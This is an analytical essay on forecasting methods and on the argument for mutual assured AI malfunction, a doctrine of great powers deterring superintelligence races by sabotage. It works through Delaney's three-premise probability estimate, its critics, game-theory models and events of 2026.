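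Assumption-based planning is an early method of the second kind. James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The planner starts with an existing plan and goes through five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan, including the unstated ones.
2. Find those that are load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (they could fail within the life of the plan).
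3. Choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption was failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

The table applies the method to a rule that covers models above 10²⁶ operations.

| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous models use more than 10²⁶ operations | A leading model falls below the line | None is obvious, since governments can't stop efficiency from improving | Add a second trigger based on test results |
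| Officials can find out how much compute a developer used | Outside estimates differ widely from the developer's figure | Require records from the data centres that do the training | Give auditors access to the developer |
| Developers don't design models to stay below the line | Several models finish just under it | Keep the duties light | Let an agency move the line quickly |

Kaplan's disclosure is the first signpost. California's law already contains a hedge, since it requires the state's technology department to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027 and recommend changes. The hedge is weak because the legislature would still have to enact those changes.

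Intelligence agencies use a simpler, related method called the key assumptions check. Analysts write down everything that must be true for their judgement to hold. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, when it might not be true, and whether it was true once but may not be now. They then mark it as well supported, supported with reservations, or unsupported. In the case of Iraq's tanker trucks, analysts would have had to write down "trucks like these are at a site only for chemical weapons" and ask how anyone knew.

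It is one of the structured analytic techniques, a family of written procedures that US agencies adopted widely after the intelligence failures over Iraq. Researchers have seldom tested these techniques, and the results are mixed. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared two groups of intelligence analysts on a problem with known probabilities. One group had just learned analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts score each piece of evidence against every explanation. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the untrained group's. Adjusting the analysts' answers to add up to 100%, then averaging them, cut the error by 61%.

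A more favourable RAND study from 2016 reviewed a sample of intelligence reports and found that those using structured techniques tended to consider a wider range of outcomes. However, the analysts had chosen when to use a technique, so the difference may have come from the analysts or their topics. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked students to imagine that a plan had already failed and to explain why, an exercise known as a premortem. It reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Because the plan was hypothetical, the experiment could not show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

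None of these studies tested the key assumptions check by itself, and none was about AI policy. On this evidence, the techniques are worth using to find assumptions that a writer has missed, but a reader shouldn't trust a probability more because the writer used one of them. To estimate a probability, it seems better to ask several people separately, make each person's answers consistent, and take the average.

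## A worked assessment of the argument for deterrence by AI sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), is about how great powers will behave as superintelligence comes closer. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival that tries to build superintelligence alone. The rival may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or it may keep control and dominate every other state. They expect states to threaten to disable the project rather than wait to find out which. If threats fail, states will carry them out, starting with covert interference and ending, if necessary, with physical attacks on infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no state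 will dare to race, because large AI projects are hard to hide or protect. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend making this arrangement more stable by having states tell each other which projects they would disrupt, agree on steps of escalation and allow inspections. They prefer this to a hands-off approach to AI, a moratorium or an attempt at monopoly.

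The paper presents MAIM as the situation states are already in, whereas in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* the same authors "expect it will become the default regime". The later version of the forecast is easier to defend, since the absence of such a regime today doesn't count against it.

### Delaney's three premises

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025) reduces the argument to three premises and gives each a probability. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, and had already co-written a critique of MAIM. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and that China is considering sabotage.

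1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and nobody else has anything similar (70%).
2. If so, China will take action against American AI projects (60%). Delaney counts this premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months.
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

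For China, losing nearly all its power means either that the Communist Party falls or that the country stops being a great power. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney concludes that threats or attacks will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone.

### What China will expect

The main reason to accept premise 1 is that AI may soon do AI research by itself. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call this an intelligence recursion and argue that it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. A country six months ahead has twice its rival's ability if the relevant ability doubles every six months, but 64 times its rival's ability if automated research cuts the doubling time to one month.

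Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, had doubted that such a gap would open. China had stayed about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, and it could probably steal an American model. Even against a country with much better AI, it could protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will give one country absolute superiority.

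Nearly all of this concerns what superintelligence would do to China, whereas Premise 1 concerns what China's leaders will expect it to do. They could overestimate or underestimate its effects. Delaney gives two reasons why their expectations should be accurate: China will watch American projects closely, and progress will probably be slow enough to notice. But he also points out that spying on a project is much easier than predicting its effect on world politics, and that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods lead to superintelligence.

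Separating the two questions shows how much the difference matters. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an American superintelligence really would disempower China. Suppose also that China will expect this with a probability of 80% if it is true and 30% if it is false. The probability of premise 1 is then

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%

If new technical evidence raises the chance that the danger is real from 60% to 80%, the probability of premise 1 rises only to 70%. Evidence about Chinese leaders' thinking would often be more useful than another argument about how fast AI can improve itself.

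The little evidence on belief mostly counts against premise 1 for now. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching and treat the competition as gradual. They may think differently when a superintelligence looks close. Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow, which is partly why he gives the premise a 70% chance of being true.

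### Whether China will act

If Chinese leaders come to expect disempowerment, they have a strong motive to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no American promise would reassure them, because a country with total superiority could break its promises without consequences. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the perceived need to strike first could become overwhelming even with incomplete information.

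*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites as precedents the Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear research and later cyberattacks on the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea. These cases show that governments will sabotage rivals' weapons programmes, including in peacetime. They are weaker evidence about what China and the United States would do to each other, because each target was either much weaker than the saboteurs or already at war with them. Sabotage also did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

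In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible. As Mazarr later summarised their case, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough that nobody could define.

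*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develops the problem of definition. It sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern red lines, the limits that a rival must not cross. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, others must be able to see it cross, and everyone must know where the line is. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. MIRI replies that this would be a very late point to react, and that developers could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack.

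Hendrycks and Khoja think red lines can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. This is a good reply to the claim that deterrence needs an exact threshold. But the example counts against premise 2, because the threat deters cyberattacks, which are among the means China would use. Wildeford and Delaney had cited the same kind of American threat as a reason to expect China to hold back.

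China's options may also narrow over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to covert and cyber sabotage, deterrence would depend only on threatening missile attacks. Such threats would be less credible and more dangerous to carry out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues admit.

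### Whether the United States will back down

Delaney's best reason for premise 3 is that most Americans care far more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. A settlement would leave the United States secure and prosperous. China might also accept limits on its own AI, because a government worried enough to attack a foreign superintelligence project would probably worry about its own too.

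American leaders might think China was bluffing, or fear that voters would see a settlement as surrender. They could threaten massive retaliation in advance, or move AI development to places that are harder to attack. Delaney thinks such protection would take a lot of time, effort and money, which might let China catch up.

A harder problem is that sabotage may cost a racing country nothing it wouldn't lose by stopping. Rehman and colleagues point out that a government that halts its project loses it, just as it would after a successful attack. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to the government and a failed attempt costs 5. If s is the chance of succeeding despite sabotage, racing is worthwhile when

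s × 100 > (1 − s) × 5

which is true for any s above about 5%. Sabotage that works nine times in ten would not be enough. MIRI makes a similar argument, that sabotage would delay a project without denying it success, so the threat would have to extend to things other than AI. That would bring a much greater risk of war.

The MIRI paper also mentions two simulation games in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both countries continued more slowly, and the author had not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development. A few games are weak evidence about real governments, but they show that the United States might neither back down nor start a world war, an outcome that Delaney's premise 3 makes easy to overlook.

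Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their proposals would be useful even if a state raced regardless. Its rivals could direct their threats at the most dangerous methods and so push it towards safer ones, and protecting the project would use up money that could have gone into research. This may be right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the original one. A reader should not count evidence that a policy would slow a race as evidence that a threat would prevent one. Hendrycks and Khoja do add that they doubt any state would race at all costs if it expected this response.

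### Multiplying without independence

Delaney describes his premises as "largely independent" before he multiplies their probabilities. The chain rule doesn't require independence, because the second and third probabilities are already conditional on the earlier premises being true.

Taken literally, independence would also be implausible, because it would mean that China was equally likely to attack American AI projects whether or not it saw them as a threat. Suppose the chance of a damaging attack is 60% if China expects disempowerment and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 43.5%. Someone who assumed independence and used that figure for premise 2 would get 18% instead of 25%.

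Delaney may have meant only that no hidden factor makes all his estimates too high or too low together. But how cautious the American government turns out to be, at least, could be such a factor.

### When each side anticipates the other

Delaney himself notes that China will choose what to do partly by guessing how the United States will respond. The three premises therefore don't describe a simple sequence in which China forms a belief, China acts and the United States responds.

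Suppose China counts disempowerment as a loss of 100 and a major war as a loss of 200, and would lose nothing if the United States backed down. If Chinese leaders are certain of disempowerment unless they act, they should attack when they think the chance of the United States backing down is above 50%. If they think the chance of disempowerment is only 60%, that threshold rises to 70%. Leaders who shared Delaney's estimate for premise 3, a 60% chance that the United States backs down, would attack if they were certain of disempowerment but wait if they thought it only 60% likely.

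This affects the product. Imagine that the next American government is equally likely to be cautious or hawkish, and that China can tell which.

| American government | Chance that China acts | Chance that the United States then backs down | Product with 70% for premise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Hawkish | 30% | 40% | 8% |

On average, China attacks 60% of the time, and an American government picked at random would back down 60% of the time, as in Delaney's estimates. But the average of the last column is 29%, because China mostly attacks the government that is likely to back down. When China attacks, the United States backs down 70% of the time.

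The example also shows why a reader can't test this chain by changing one number at a time. A hawkish government lowers premise 3 from 60% to 40%, which alone would reduce the product to 17%. But fear of that government also makes China less likely to act, so the product falls to 8%.

American leaders may also decide not to race at all if they expect China to attack and expect to give in afterwards. Deterrence will then have worked without an attack or any delay caused by one, so premise 2 will be false. The 25% therefore leaves out the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues most want. If there is a 10% chance that threats alone prevent a race when Delaney's chain fails, the total becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 33%.

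Game theorists analyze choices of this kind by looking for stable pairs of decisions, in which neither side would gain by changing its decision alone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the United States and China this way. In its simplest game, played once, the two countries would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does.

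Invented payoffs can reproduce this structure. Each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur gets 4 and the victim 0. Sabotage is then the better choice whatever the other country does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. If the victim of one-sided sabotage can punish the saboteur afterwards, reducing the saboteur's payoff to 2, mutual restraint becomes stable because 3 is more than 2. Mutual sabotage remains stable too, so each country does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do.

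Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first make the situation less stable, while shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation. His simplest model supports the idea that rivals have reason to sabotage each other. It gives much less support to deterrence, since in a stable state of mutual sabotage both countries are carrying out the threat.

### What the 25% is a probability of

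Delaney's stated conclusion is that the United States does not develop superintelligence alone, but he then describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months "and quite possibly much longer". That description also doesn't fit premise 2, which already includes a six-month delay. By his estimates, the chance of that delay is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, whether or not the United States backs down afterwards.

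| Outcome | Probability on Delaney's numbers |
|---|---|
| Attacks delay American AI by at least six months | At least 42% |
| The same, and the United States then backs down | 25% |
| The same, and it stays backed down until others have similar AI | 25% multiplied by the chance that the settlement lasts |

If the settlement has an even chance of lasting, the figure in the bottom row is about 13%, before adding other routes such as threats that work without an attack. Delaney warns that a deterrence regime might not last, because a country could secretly break out of it, but he doesn't say how likely this is.

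He may have intended premise 2 to mean a serious attempt at sabotage that would cause a delay only if the United States gave in. His discussion fits that reading, because he waits until premise 3 to consider whether attacks would work. But a reader who follows the written definition has to judge that under premise 2, and could easily count the same doubt twice.

The chain also omits a premise between 1 and 2, that China expects an exclusively American superintelligence. China might believe that such a superintelligence would be a disaster and still not expect it, because it thinks either that it can keep up or that superintelligence is decades away. Delaney includes the first possibility among his reasons against premise 2, so his 60% should allow for it. Stating the missing premise separately would make it easier to see which reports about Chinese thinking should change that number.

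### What happened in 2026

*Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in August 2026, examined China's view of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. This is evidence against premise 1 as a description of the present, though the trend favours it. CNAS also argues that a country with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and military power, and might not always succeed. That bears on the facts behind premise 1 and only indirectly on China's beliefs.

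If AI keeps speeding up AI research, as METR found it doing at Anthropic, that strengthens the argument, because a lead of a few months will be worth more and Chinese officials will find it harder to dismiss an intelligence recursion as science fiction. But the same finding weakens premise 2, because AI is taking over research gradually while people still direct it. This is the blurred approach to a red line that MIRI described. Anthropic also redacted details that a foreign government would have to learn by spying.

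Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their meeting in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A working channel could make premise 3 more likely to be true by making a mutual slowdown easier to negotiate. It could also make premise 2 less likely to be true, since China could try negotiating before it turned to sabotage. A slowdown might therefore become more likely even as an attack followed by an American retreat became less likely.

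The American export controls of June 2026 also bear on premise 3. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker but admits that private companies make many of the decisions. Anthropic's compliance suggests that a president who wanted to back down could make companies comply. But stopping every company from training new models for years would be much harder than getting one company to withdraw two products.

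None of these events tests the central forecast, because no country has publicly treated a rival's AI project as a reason for war. In 2025, MIRI asked why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other over AI, beyond export controls. One possible answer is that they don't yet believe premise 1. If so, the lack of threats and sabotage so far is weak evidence of what they would do once they believed it.

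### How far the answer can move

The probabilities below are invented to represent positions in the debate, except for Delaney's estimates. Neither the RAND critics nor Hendrycks and Khoja gave numbers.

| Position | China expects disempowerment | China acts | The United States backs down | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimates | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Every premise 10 points higher | 80% | 70% | 70% | 39% |
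| Every premise 10 points lower | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Chinese leaders keep seeing AI as a gradual contest | 40% | 60% | 60% | 14% |
| Sabotage is hardly credible, as the RAND critics argue | 70% | 20% | 60% | 8% |
| States see the danger and act on it, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue | 90% | 85% | 80% | 61% |

Two careful people could easily differ by 10 points, so the 25% is best read as a range of 15% to 40% for someone who broadly shares Delaney's view. The largest disagreement is over premise 2, which also depends most on the other premises.

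People's views on premise 2 may depend on how they imagine superintelligence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after the supposed arrival of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. This suggests that belief in a first-mover advantage makes people readier to act, though participants who already favoured aggression may have found that belief more appealing. The exercises also concerned advice to the US government, and Chinese officials might reason differently.

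### From the forecast to the recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper did not make clear whether MAIM was a prediction or a proposal. A reader defending the paper in the comments conceded that this "could have been clearer". A prediction and a proposal need different support, since someone could think MAIM is likely but terrible, or unlikely but worth a great effort to bring about.

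For the recommendation, one also has to accept several claims that the 25% doesn't cover:

- The proposed measures would make deterrence more stable. MIRI finds a circularity here, since states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when to threaten it.
- The time gained would make AI safer by enough to justify any added risk of war.
- A future that the United States shares with China is acceptable compared with one that the United States dominates.
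- Nothing else would do better at a similar cost.

Some invented numbers show how the second claim might work. Suppose an unrestrained race carries a 3% risk of nuclear war and a 20% risk that people lose control of AI, and that deterrence changes these to 9% and 12%. Counting loss of control as a loss of 1 and nuclear war as a loss of w, deterrence is better if

0.09w + 0.12 < 0.03w + 0.20

which means that w must be below about 1.3. If the slower pace reduced the risk of losing control only to 18%, w would have to be below a third. Two people could agree on Delaney's 25% and still reach opposite recommendations because they disagree about the alignment problem, or about how a nuclear war would affect the long-term future.

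Hendrycks and Khoja offer an answer to part of this. They say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself, since frightened states would consider sabotage with or without a doctrine. On this view, their proposals only make an existing danger more orderly. The defence is good if states would turn to sabotage by default, so it relies on the forecast. If they would not, announcing the doctrine might create the danger it was meant to manage, much as Leicht feared that forecasts of securitisation would help bring securitisation about.

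MAIM now has to be compared with more alternatives than when the paper appeared. MIRI would draw the red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These are easier to monitor, but stopping there would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Two of the RAND critics have since proposed strategies built on resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards because it depends on first strikes that work, while MAD kept the peace by making a first strike useless.

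These strategies conflict with MAIM in practice. Delaney notes that a government that favours MAIM should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what its projects are doing and disrupt them without using missiles. A government that follows Mazarr would harden and disperse its projects. If the United States succeeded in doing so, premise 2 would become less likely and the forecast would probably fail, which Mazarr would count as a success. Delaney also lists measures that make sense on either view, including research on how to verify an agreement and technical work on alignment. A government could fund those without deciding whether the 25% is right.
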